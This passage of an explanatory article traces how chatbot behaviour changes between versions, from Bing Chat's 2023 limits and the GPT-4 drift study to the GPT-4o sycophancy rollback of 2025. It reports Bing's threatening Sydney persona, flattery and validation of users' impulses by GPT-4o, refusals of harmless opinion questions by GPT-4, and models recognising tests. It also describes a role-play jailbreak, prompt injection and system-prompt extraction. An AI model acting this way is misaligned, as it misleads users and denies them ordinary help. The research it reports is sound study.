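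Microsoft's explanation, that long sessions confuse the model, fits the session limit well but doesn't explain the daily one. If clearing the conversation removes the confusion, the eleventh conversation of the day should start no more confused than the first. The explanation also doesn't obviously account for AFP's exchange, which as reported was an answer to a single request. It probably fits conversations like Roose's better than it fits the reported incidents as a whole.

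### Why a cap works without a correction

Bing's model received the recent conversation and the top search results with each new message, so every turn added to its input. Once a conversation contains a quarrel or a love scene, the model is likely to produce more of the same. The AI Incident Database's *Improv AI* compares Roose's conversation to improvised theatre, in which a performer accepts a partner's premise and builds on it.

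Suppose h_t is the chance that reply t is bad, given that the earlier replies were fine. The chance of at least one bad reply in a conversation of T turns is 1 − (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)…(1 − h_T). Retraining the model, if it works, lowers the values of h, while a cap on conversation length lowers T and leaves h unchanged.

As an invented example, suppose the chance of a bad reply, h, is 0.05% on each of the first 14 turns and 2% on each turn after that. With the same model, a person who uses all 5 permitted turns has about a 0.25% chance of getting at least one bad reply, compared with 12% over 20 turns and 28% over 30. A cap is an effective emergency measure when failures cluster late in conversations, but each turn the developer restores removes some of that protection unless it has fixed something else in the meantime.

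The 5-turn cap affected people who had done nothing wrong. Microsoft defended it by saying that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But the second figure doesn't show how many conversations a 5-turn limit would cut short. If each question and each reply counts as a message, 50 messages make 25 turns, and Microsoft gave no figure for conversations of between 5 and 25 turns. Two days earlier, it had welcomed the use of chat for social entertainment and general discovery, the uses the cap restricted most. Ordinary searches also counted against the daily allowance at first.

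### Loosening the limits

Users protested, and Microsoft raised the limits in a February 21 post, *The new Bing and Edge*, which also announced tests of a setting that lets users choose a Precise, Balanced or Creative tone. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reports that the company intended to bring back longer chats "responsibly". Later increases are harder to trace because Microsoft announced most of them through its executives' Twitter accounts.

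| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day | Where the change became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | no limit | no limit | launch of the preview |
| February 17 | 5 | 50 | company post |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 | company post |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 | tweet by Parakhin |
| March 4 | 8 | 100 | users' reports, then a tweet by Parakhin |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 | tweet by Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president |
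| later in March | 15 | 150 | tweet by Mehdi |
| by March 31 | 20 | 200 | users' reports, then a tweet by another vice president |
| June 2 | 30 | 300 | release notes |

Much of this record comes from the trade press. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) reports the February 24 change. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) covers the early March change and notes that Microsoft published no press release or blog post about it. Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) cover the two changes after March 8.

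By the end of March, a conversation could again run past 15 questions, the length at which Microsoft had said problems arose. The company had either improved something else or accepted more risk. Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) reproduces a tweet in which Mehdi said that "Engineering making steady progress with quality of experience" had given the company confidence to raise the limit on March 8. The new tone settings may have been part of that progress, since one of the two original explanations for the problems concerned tone. Microsoft published no comparison of long conversations before and after the changes.

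### Could anyone reproduce it?

The behaviour was hard to reproduce even before the cap. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, tried the prompts from the published stories and never got the same result. He wondered whether Microsoft was updating the chatbot, and the company said it was changing Bing daily. The chatbot's input also included search results, which changed too, and that week many of them were presumably news stories about its bad behaviour. Thompson eventually drew out the Sydney persona by following up on von Hagen's report that the chatbot had threatened him for publishing its rules.

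After February 17, nobody outside Microsoft could repeat a conversation as long as Roose's to test whether the model would still behave the same way, so people had to look for other ways to bring out the behavior. In April 2023, Cristiano Giardina built a web page that used prompt injection to bring back a chatbot that wrote like Sydney, which suggests that the tendency had survived at least two months of changes. In February 2024, users again published threatening replies from the chatbot, by then renamed Copilot. Microsoft answered that people had deliberately bypassed its safety filters and that normal use would not produce such replies. The underlying model may also have changed by then, so the 2024 replies are weak evidence about the weights of February 2023.

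The transcripts show that the failures happened, which Microsoft acknowledged in general terms. They don't show how often, because people posted the conversations that went wrong and nobody counted the others. They also don't show which fix mattered, because Microsoft introduced the session cap, the daily cap and the ban on discussing Bing on the same Friday. The ban alone would have stopped many of the conversations people were posting.

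According to Microsoft's April document, red-teamers from different regions kept attacking the product after release, and the company added their findings to the datasets it used to improve it. Staff also updated their automated measurements of harmful content and reassessed the product each time it or a safeguard changed. The document reports no scores from these measurements or assessments, and no figure for how often GPT-4's labels agreed with those of human reviewers. It covers the events of February in one paragraph, headed "Limiting conversational drift", which gives very long sessions as the cause of answers that were "repetitive, unhelpful, or inconsistent with new Bing's intended tone".

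## Comparing ChatGPT with itself months apart

Outsiders could use only the current version of Bing Chat, so they couldn't compare it with an earlier one. They could compare versions of ChatGPT's models, because OpenAI offered dated copies, called snapshots, through its API. For a time, the March 2023 and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both available, and three researchers at Stanford and Berkeley put the same questions to both. Their study became a standard reference for the claim that a chatbot can change while its name stays the same, and the dispute over the study showed how easily people can misread such a change.

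### March and June 2023

The first draft of *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) appeared in July 2023 and covered four tasks: recognising prime numbers, responding to sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. The final version added opinion surveys, a medical licensing exam and questions that require combining several facts.

The safety test used 100 requests that a chatbot should not answer directly, and the researchers labelled every reply by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 rose from 2% to 8%. The researchers then repeated the test with a jailbreak, a message written to get around a model's safety training. They chose the one with the most votes in a large public collection. It casts the model as an amoral character in a story. With the jailbreak, GPT-4's answer rate fell from 78% to 31%,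 and GPT-3.5's stayed close to 100%.

| Measured by Chen and colleagues | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive requests answered | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Same requests with a jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Prime numbers recognised (first draft) | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| Code accepted as written | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Code accepted after removing extra text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

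Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably given GPT-4 a stronger safety layer in June. They were guessing from the replies, since answer rates can't show whether a change came from new training or a new filter. They also noticed that GPT-4's refusals had become less informative. In March it had often written a paragraph explaining why it refused, but in June it tended to apologise in one sentence. It also answered far fewer harmless questions. On 1,506 questions from public opinion polls, its response rate fell from 97.6% to 22.1%, often because it replied that an AI has no personal opinions. The test can't show whether OpenAI intended that change or caused it by accident.

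### Changed behaviour and lost ability

The prime-number test got most of the attention. DW's *Is ChatGPT getting dumber?* was one of many news stories to report that GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The same month, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They noticed that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so the right answer was always yes.

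Narayanan and Kapoor gave the same models 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called these prime too, and the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. The models usually didn't do the calculation. A typical reply listed the divisors to try, then gave an answer without dividing by any of them. So the 97.6% and the 2.4% mostly measured which answer each version gave by default, and all four versions were about equally bad at the task.

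Their general point was that a model's behaviour can change while its abilities stay the same. A model gets its abilities from pre-training, a long and expensive first stage that developers don't repeat for an existing model. Post-training, which is cheap enough to repeat often, affects which abilities the model displays in response to a given prompt. One would therefore expect an update to change behaviour a lot and ability only a little, and the study contained no evidence that GPT-4 had lost an ability. Zaharia confirmed that he and his co-authors weren't accusing OpenAI of making the model worse on purpose. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to say, in general, whether either model was improving.

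Chen and colleagues revised the study to include composite numbers, and in the final version GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84% in March to 51% in June. The June figure fits the critics' account well, since a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% if half the numbers are prime. But a model that nearly always says "prime" couldn't have reached 84% in March. The choice of composites may explain this mismatch. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30, since a model can often spot those by a shortcut. The revised study includes at least one such number, 4323, which GPT-4 got wrong by claiming that dividing it by 3 leaves a remainder.

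The revision also shows that a single reply can reveal little about how a model works. The critics had quoted a reply about the number 19997 in which GPT-4 did no division. When Chen and colleagues asked the same version again, it wrote out 33 divisions.

A new task in the final version, counting the "happy numbers" in a short range, bears more directly on ability. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. In March, telling GPT-4 to think step by step raised its accuracy from 27.0% to 83.6%. In June, the same instruction raised it only from 32.0% to 35.2%, and the model mostly answered that there was exactly one happy number. This is a real loss for anyone who relied on that instruction, but it is compatible with the view Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) put forward in a later talk, *Is ChatGPT is getting worse over time?*, that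 people needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same ability.

The coding result changed most in the revision. The June version of GPT-4 had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the automatic checker rejected them. Once the researchers removed the marks, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. A formatting change could also make a model seem to improve. On questions that required several facts, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because in March it had found correct answers but written them in a form that the surrounding software couldn't read.

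The distinction between ability and behaviour reassured people who used GPT-4 for maths, but it is less reassuring about safety. Developers make safety fixes to change behaviour, so they want results like the fall from 21% to 5%. By the critics' argument, though, the model could probably still answer the requests it now refused. The jailbreak figures support this, since in June a story that anyone could copy from a website still got answers to 31% of the requests.

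Average accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. On the medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points between the versions, yet 27.9% of its answers were different. The June version corrected some of the old mistakes but made slightly more new ones.

### How many attempts a comparison needs

Some of those answers would have differed without any update, because a language model generates text partly at random and the same version can answer the same question in two ways. Chen and colleagues measured this by running each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the opinion questions. The March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions, and the June version's on 7.0%. Between March and June, 27% of the answers changed, far more than this randomness can explain.

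Failure rates need the same care. Suppose a chatbot's true failure rate is p1 before a fix and p2 after it, and a tester makes n attempts on each version. The measured difference will vary from test to test with a standard error of √([p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / n). By the usual convention, a tester calls a difference real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by luck 5% of the time when nothing has changed. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, which statisticians call 80% power, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting p1 − p2 equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

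n ≈ 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

where 7.84 is 2.8 squared. For a fall from 2% to 1%, the top of the fraction is 0.0196 + 0.0099 and the bottom is 0.0001, so n comes to about 2,300 attempts on each version.

| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Attempts needed on each version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | about 200 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 |
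| 0.1% | 0.05% | about 47,000 |

Each row halves the failure rate, and the amount of testing needed to show the drop grows roughly in proportion to how rare the failure is. This is a problem for safety work because the failures that remain after several rounds of fixing are rare.

By the same formula, detecting GPT-4's fall from 21% to 5% takes about 65 requests per version, and the 2023 study used 100. Detecting GPT-3.5's rise from 2% to 8% takes about 200, so the study was too small to detect it reliably. GPT-3.5 answered ten requests in total, two in March and eight in June. If nothing had changed and the two sets of answers were unrelated, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. The improvement in GPT-4's corrected code, from 26 to 35 problems out of 50, is also small enough to leave some doubt.

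Because both versions got the same 100 requests, a sharper test would count only the requests they handled differently. If the two requests that GPT-3.5 answered in March were among the eight it answered in June, then six requests changed, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. The percentages don't show whether the two were among the eight, but Chen and colleagues released the replies, so anyone can check.

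A tester who sees no failures can't conclude that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent attempts without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/n. Team B's retrained refund chatbot had no failures in 100 attempts, but it could still be making false promises to 3% of customers. Showing with the same confidence that a rate is below 0.05%, the figure given for the automated attacker GPT-Red, would take about 6,000 attempts without a failure.

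Both formulas assume the attempts are independent, and they often aren't. Team A ran 20 conversations five times each, and all seven of its failures came from three of those conversations. If repeated runs of one conversation have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 attempts give about as much information as 33 independent ones (100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5)).

These problems led Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, to propose treating before-and-after tests like laboratory measurements. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) starts with a reported rise in bad answers from 0.4% to 0.9% and asks how anyone would know that it was real. By the formula above, checking would take about 4,000 answers from each version. Kaplan's method begins with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model and should find no difference. It then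 measures deliberate changes to learn how small a change the test can detect. When the test finds nothing, the tester reports how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan writes six paraphrases of each question but counts the question as the independent unit because the paraphrases, like Team A's repeated runs, provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

Kaplan tried this on two small open-weight models after training them on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a copy trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. A test at one reasoning setting can therefore miss a change that users will see at another.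 Anthropic changed this kind of setting when it reduced Claude Code's default reasoning.

Most before-and-after tests also rely on another AI model to judge the replies. Kaplan argues that an imperfect judge does little harm here because its biases affect both measurements and cancel out. That holds only if the judge makes the same mistakes on both versions, and Chouldechova and colleagues showed that it may not. With GPT-4, a judge that sometimes mistook a long, careful refusal for an answer would have recorded an improvement in June simply because the refusals had become shorter. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the replies themselves.

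### When the attackers' instructions change

A fixed list of questions can measure change precisely, but red teams don't work from one. People or attacker models write new attacks in each exercise, following instructions that the organisers may have rewritten since the last one. Xu and colleagues noticed in 2020 that workers did better at breaking chatbots after their instructions changed. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) measures how large such effects can be.

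They first reviewed 228 earlier pieces of work, 38 with human attackers and 190 with automated ones. The instructions differed along thirteen dimensions, including length, how narrowly they specified the harm, and whether they gave examples. Some teams published their instructions in full, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and others reported results without describing the instructions.

Feffer and colleagues took five real sets of instructions, including those of Ganguli and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues. A language model rewrote each for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) at three levels of detail, which made 45 sets. An attacker model then wrote 100 attacks from each set, and the team sent them all to five models with public weights. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable responses. The attacker, the method for refining attacks and the judge stayed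 the same throughout.

Attacks written from instructions that included examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, against 14.4% without. Attacks succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. Short and long instructions both had higher success rates than medium ones. The level of detail had a smaller effect on average but a large one in some cases. For physical harm, the most heavily guarded of the five models failed 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only the general category, and about 5% of the time when they were more specific. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe danger triggers the model's refusals, while a vague request does not.

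Changing the kind of harm changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and changing the target model changed them by about 1.31. The team repeated the work with a commercial model, first as attacker and then as target, and found the same patterns. The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence about the kind of harm. Each set of source instructions either had them or didn't, and with only five sources, something else in the same texts may be responsible. The attackers were models, so the size of the effect on human testers is unknown.

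That uncertainty matters little for comparing two exercises, because the instructions made a difference whichever feature caused it. Suppose a developer's March exercise uses instructions with examples and its June exercise uses instructions without them. If the results match the study's averages, the failure rate will fall from 21.7% to 14.4%, and the developer will seem to have removed a third of the failures even if the model hasn't changed. With about 430 attempts in each exercise, that difference would usually be statistically significant, because the test only checks whether chance could explain it. Feffer and colleagues conclude that exercises with different instructions are not comparable. Where publishing the wording would be dangerous, they want teams to describe it along the thirteen dimensions instead.

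### Names that point to new weights

Chen and colleagues could compare two versions because each snapshot had its own name. Other API names are pointers that OpenAI moves to new weights from time to time. One of them, "chat-latest", points to the newest model available in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists an update to it on August 6, 2026, and OpenAI listed another on October 7.

Samuel Paech runs an open benchmark called Spiral-Bench, in which one model plays a troubled or conspiracy-minded user in 20-turn conversations with the model under test. A third model grades each reply for flattery, encouragement of delusions, pushback and similar behaviours. Paech tested "gpt-5-chat-latest" in August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), which Paech co-wrote, reports a test of the same model name that October, using 14 of the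 same opening messages. Harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one in August, but helpful ones led by a similar margin in October.

Fourteen conversations per test is a small sample, but a reversal this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The team also tested GPT-4o in August and October and got about the same results. This is a partial check on the set-up, because a change in it would probably have moved GPT-4o's scores as well. Anyone who assumed that nothing else had changed would have taken the October result for a successful fix, while anyone who assumed that ChatGPT was a single model would have thought it contradicted the August result.

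Kirgis and colleagues also had research assistants paste the simulated user's messages into the ChatGPT website by hand, because people use the website, not the API. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, and on the website it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5 the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction. OpenAI's documentation presents the API models as a way to evaluate ChatGPT, so the difference may come from instructions or filters that only the website has. Chen and colleagues also tested through the API, so their results describe the models behind ChatGPT and may not match what its users saw.

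Regular testing can at least show when a chatbot's behavior changed. *ChatLog* (Tu, Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tracked ChatGPT's scores through 2023 and found that they moved mainly between March and April and between June and July. Between March and April, the score on a reading test fell from 58.07% to 48.20%. The team suspected new versions at those points, but scores alone can't confirm this or show what OpenAI had altered.

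### Retired models

OpenAI eventually shuts down even snapshots with fixed names. A post on its developer forum, *Deprecation notice*, lists March 26, 2026 as the shutdown date for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Once OpenAI turns it off, people can reanalyse the replies that Chen and colleagues saved but can't ask the old model anything new. The same post lists February 17, 2026 for the GPT-4o name that Kirgis and colleagues tested. OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but said that it would stay in the API.

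Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 each lasted 12 to 13 months from the date in their names, and requests to them now fail. The company acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies. The version of its API dated October 21, 2026 also no longer accepts the temperature setting, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Testers often set temperature to zero to make results easier to repeat, as Feffer and colleagues did. Anyone testing Claude through that version of the API has to make more attempts to allow for the randomness.

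In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on past models, users' attachment to them and the possibility that the models have interests. Storing the weights is cheap, but Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available to the public grows roughly in line with their number, which is why it retires them. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes one exception so far. Paying users can still talk to Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, and researchers can apply to use it through the API. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models.

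Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights would lapse if the company closed, and suggests that it arrange for somebody else to take them over. A more immediate limit is that, until Anthropic gives others access to the stored weights, only its own staff can run an old model beside a new one to check whether a fix worked. The promise also doesn't mention the system prompts and filters that surrounded each model, and without them even the staff could not recreate the chatbot that users had.

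Models with public weights avoid most of this problem, because anyone who has downloaded a version can keep it. Feffer and colleagues could therefore attack the first and third releases of Mistral-7B-Instruct in the same experiment.

### Running the same probes on each version

Testers who can't keep an old model can still compare versions by running the same test on each one while it is available. Spiral-Bench made the August and October comparison possible because Paech had published its method and opening messages. Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic released in October 2025, applies a similar idea to many more kinds of behaviour. A tester describes a situation in a few sentences, such as a user asking for help covering up a fraud. An auditor model then simulates the user and any tools the situation requires, and a judge model scores the conversation. Because the code is public, outsiders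 can run the same descriptions on each new version of any model they can access.

A tool like this reuses the same descriptions, but the conversations differ because the auditor adapts to each reply. Two versions of a chatbot will receive different messages after the first turn, and even an unchanged chatbot will score differently from one run to the next, so testers need to run each description many times and include a null test. An advantage is that a developer can't train a model to pass simply by showing it the exact messages. But some models can recognise a test, which Kaplan counts among the limits of any method based only on answers. A new version might score better partly because it has become better at recognising tests.

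The auditor and the judge are also language models, which developers eventually retire. Kirgis and colleagues used one dated version of GPT-5 to grade both the August and the October conversations, so the two sets of scores are comparable. Once OpenAI shuts that version down, anyone extending the series will have to choose a new judge and regrade the old conversations with it.

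## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

Outsiders who compared versions of ChatGPT could measure a change but had to guess what OpenAI had done to cause it. In 2025 OpenAI described one such change itself. On April 25 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning overly flattering and agreeable. It withdrew the update within days and on May 2 published a long account of how it had built and tested the update and missed the problem. OpenAI listed several changes that may have contributed but didn't say how much each one did.

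Besides complimenting users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. According to the investigation, staff called the new version HH and the late-March version it replaced GG. The public had no name for HH, so Lambert (2025) made one up to discuss it in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*.

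### How OpenAI built and checked the update

For an update like this, OpenAI's engineers often try many small changes to post-training, test each one separately, combine them in a single model and evaluate that model for launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the engineers produced many versions of GPT-4o in April with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety.

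OpenAI then tested each candidate model in several ways. Offline evaluations used fixed sets of questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Experts held long conversations with the model, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, though they also covered high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI reserved red-teaming for frontier models and risky new products. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's.

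None of these checks measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations mostly tested responses to users who wanted something harmful, much as Anthropic's crowdworkers had in 2022, but a flattering chatbot fails people who aren't attacking it and may enjoy the flattery. OpenAI had researchers working on mirroring and emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. The company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

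HH did best in the A/B test. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees. The expert testers were less happy with it, but OpenAI and the Times differ on how clearly they said so. OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the model was "slightly off" and some were more concerned about its tone and style, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. In the Times investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to praise users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the failure before launch. OpenAI released HH anyway because its test results were good, and later called this "the wrong call".

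Lambert rejects a suspicion, common among people he knows in AI, that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering on purpose to keep people using it. He writes that the researchers he talks to at AI laboratories have more immediate problems than user retention when they train a model's behaviour. His account is compatible with the Times investigation, because the engineers could train for other goals and the company could still choose among the resulting models partly by how often users came back.

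### Thumbs as a reward signal

The most discussed change in the update was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also reward answers for agreeing with them.

In the crowdworker projects, the people judging replies were trying to make the chatbot fail or were checking someone else's conversation. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the person who asked the question judges the answer, which may be about their own plans or writing. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. Users also rate replies immediately, so they may approve of bad advice and not go back to change the rating when it fails. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,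 a shorter explanation published before the full account, blamed too much focus on this kind of short-term feedback.

Thumbs data also differ from the comparisons Anthropic collected in 2022. Anthropic's workers chose between two replies to the same message, so only the replies differed. A thumb rates a single answer, and two rated answers can also differ in the question, the user and the user's mood. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict thumbs from single answers, and that GPT-4o then learned to score too highly with it. He argues that training a model on several rewards will raise whichever is easiest to increase. Praise is an easy way to raise the thumbs reward, because it works on almost any subject and doesn't require the model to be right. But Lambert was inferring the method from outside OpenAI, which has not described it in that detail.

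It is unclear how new this use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently never used the ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. But in its shorter explanation, OpenAI describes learning from them as an ordinary part of how it shapes its models. Both accounts could be true if earlier versions used the ratings less directly.

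Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also weakened the A/B test, because they were among the measures OpenAI compared. A model trained to get thumbs-up will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved. Ganguli and colleagues had a similar problem when they scored their models with the preference model used to train them.

### Why changes that look good alone can fail together

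Along with the thumbs signal, the update included fresher training data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually but "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

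An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan, and the primary signal scores a candid answer 8 and a flattering one 5. Three changes each help the flattering answer, the first by 1.5 points and the other two by 1 point each. The candid answer still leads by at least 1.5 points with any one change, and by at least 0.5 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.5, so adding the third change makes training favour flattery over candour.

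In this example, the problem appears only when all three changes are present. An engineer who tests each change alone therefore finds nothing wrong. Removing one change at a time from the finished model is also misleading, because removing any of the three fixes the problem, so whichever change the engineer removes first looks like the cause.

Finding such a combination by testing can take many runs, because each combination needs its own post-training and evaluation. Ten adjustments can be paired in 45 ways and combined in 1,023 ways altogether. OpenAI did not say how many adjustments went into HH, but it said that updates usually include many.

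A simpler possibility is that the thumbs signal produced a flattering model by itself. OpenAI judged the individual changes with evaluations that didn't measure sycophancy, so the scores wouldn't have shown this, and its remark that the changes looked beneficial is weak evidence that they were harmless. This possibility is closer to the account of Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who report that teams examined HH's ingredients and "discovered the culprit", which was that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

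The difference between "may have played a part" and "the culprit" could come from timing. OpenAI wrote its assessment within days of the rollback, while the Times published in November, after the company had had months to investigate. The story may also have been simplified in the retelling. Neither account mentions retraining HH without the thumbs signal and measuring its sycophancy again, which would settle the question. The thumbs signal is the best candidate for the largest contributor, since both accounts single it out and it is easy to understand how it would work. The public evidence doesn't establish how much it contributed, or whether the update would have been acceptable without it.

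The effect of memory is even harder to assess. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Lambert points out that testing this requires invented users with their own histories, and no developer can invent enough of them to cover everyone. A test on an account with no history would miss the effect.

### Release, patch and rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Its *Model Release Notes* mentioned better problem-solving, changes to when the model saves memories and "subtle changes to the way it responds", meant to guide conversations towards productive outcomes. The notes didn't mention the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users began complaining right away, and staff spent two days watching the feedback. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. It patched the system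 prompt that night and began the return to GG on Monday, April 28. According to Fortune, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow.

### The leaked prompts

While OpenAI was restoring GG, people outside the company looked for a cause in the system prompt, the one part of ChatGPT they could read. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, had encouraged them by writing on X that the company had originally launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects" and had now found an antidote. Willison (2025) compared two versions of the prompt in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. Both came from Pliny the Liberator, a hacker known for getting around the restrictions on chatbots.

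The earlier prompt told ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone and "Try to match the user's vibe". The later one told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison said the earlier prompt caused the sycophancy. OpenAI's first explanation didn't mention the "vibe" line. The next day, Willison wrote that without a denial he had decided to believe that removing the line was part of the fix.

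Willison later added a correction, writing that OpenAI had confirmed the "vibe" line wasn't the cause and that other observers had reported it had been in the prompt for much longer. He links the confirmation to his own post about OpenAI's May 2 account, but OpenAI's account never mentions the line. In it, OpenAI says only that it edited the prompt to reduce the damage, and it looks for the causes in training. The confirmation is therefore Willison's inference from what OpenAI wrote. The inference is sensible, but the account doesn't address McLaughlin's statement, which blamed the system message. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the account, points out that it also leaves open whether OpenAI changed the prompt as part of the original update.

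The comparison had two weaknesses. First, it compared the prompt in use during the failure only with the one that followed the fix. To blame a line for a change in behaviour, an investigator also needs the prompt from before the failure, because a line that was already there can't explain the change by itself. Second, a fix can work without reversing the cause. In the refund example, Team A's new sentence suppressed false promises that came from the model's weights. Likewise, an instruction against flattery can reduce flattery that came from training.

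The instruction to match the user's mood could still have contributed. It may have had little effect with GG's weights and a large one with HH's, because HH had learned to go further in pleasing people. Testing this requires running each set of weights with each prompt, and ChatGPT apparently ran all four combinations within about a week.

| Period in 2025 | Weights | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
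| Before April 24 | GG | with the "vibe" line, if the other observers are right |
| April 25 to 27 | HH | with the line |
| Late April 27 to 28 | HH | without the line |
| After the rollback | GG | apparently without the line |

An investigator could have separated the effect of the weights from that of the prompt by putting the same questions to all four combinations of the two. Ordinary users couldn't choose their combination and had no reason to start testing before April 24. OpenAI could have run the test at any time, much as xAI did that summer when it tested lines of its own prompt for the chatbot Grok. OpenAI gave no measurements, but it wrote that the prompt edit removed "much of the negative impact", which suggests that the new instructions helped and that the flattery didn't depend entirely on the old ones.

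A prompt change meant to stop flattery may also work best on the flattery people notice. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that telling a model not to be sycophantic may instead teach it "don't be sycophantic when it'll be obvious". Users complained about the lavish praise, so a fix that removed the praise but not the model's tendency to agree with them would have ended many of the complaints.

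### The version that came back

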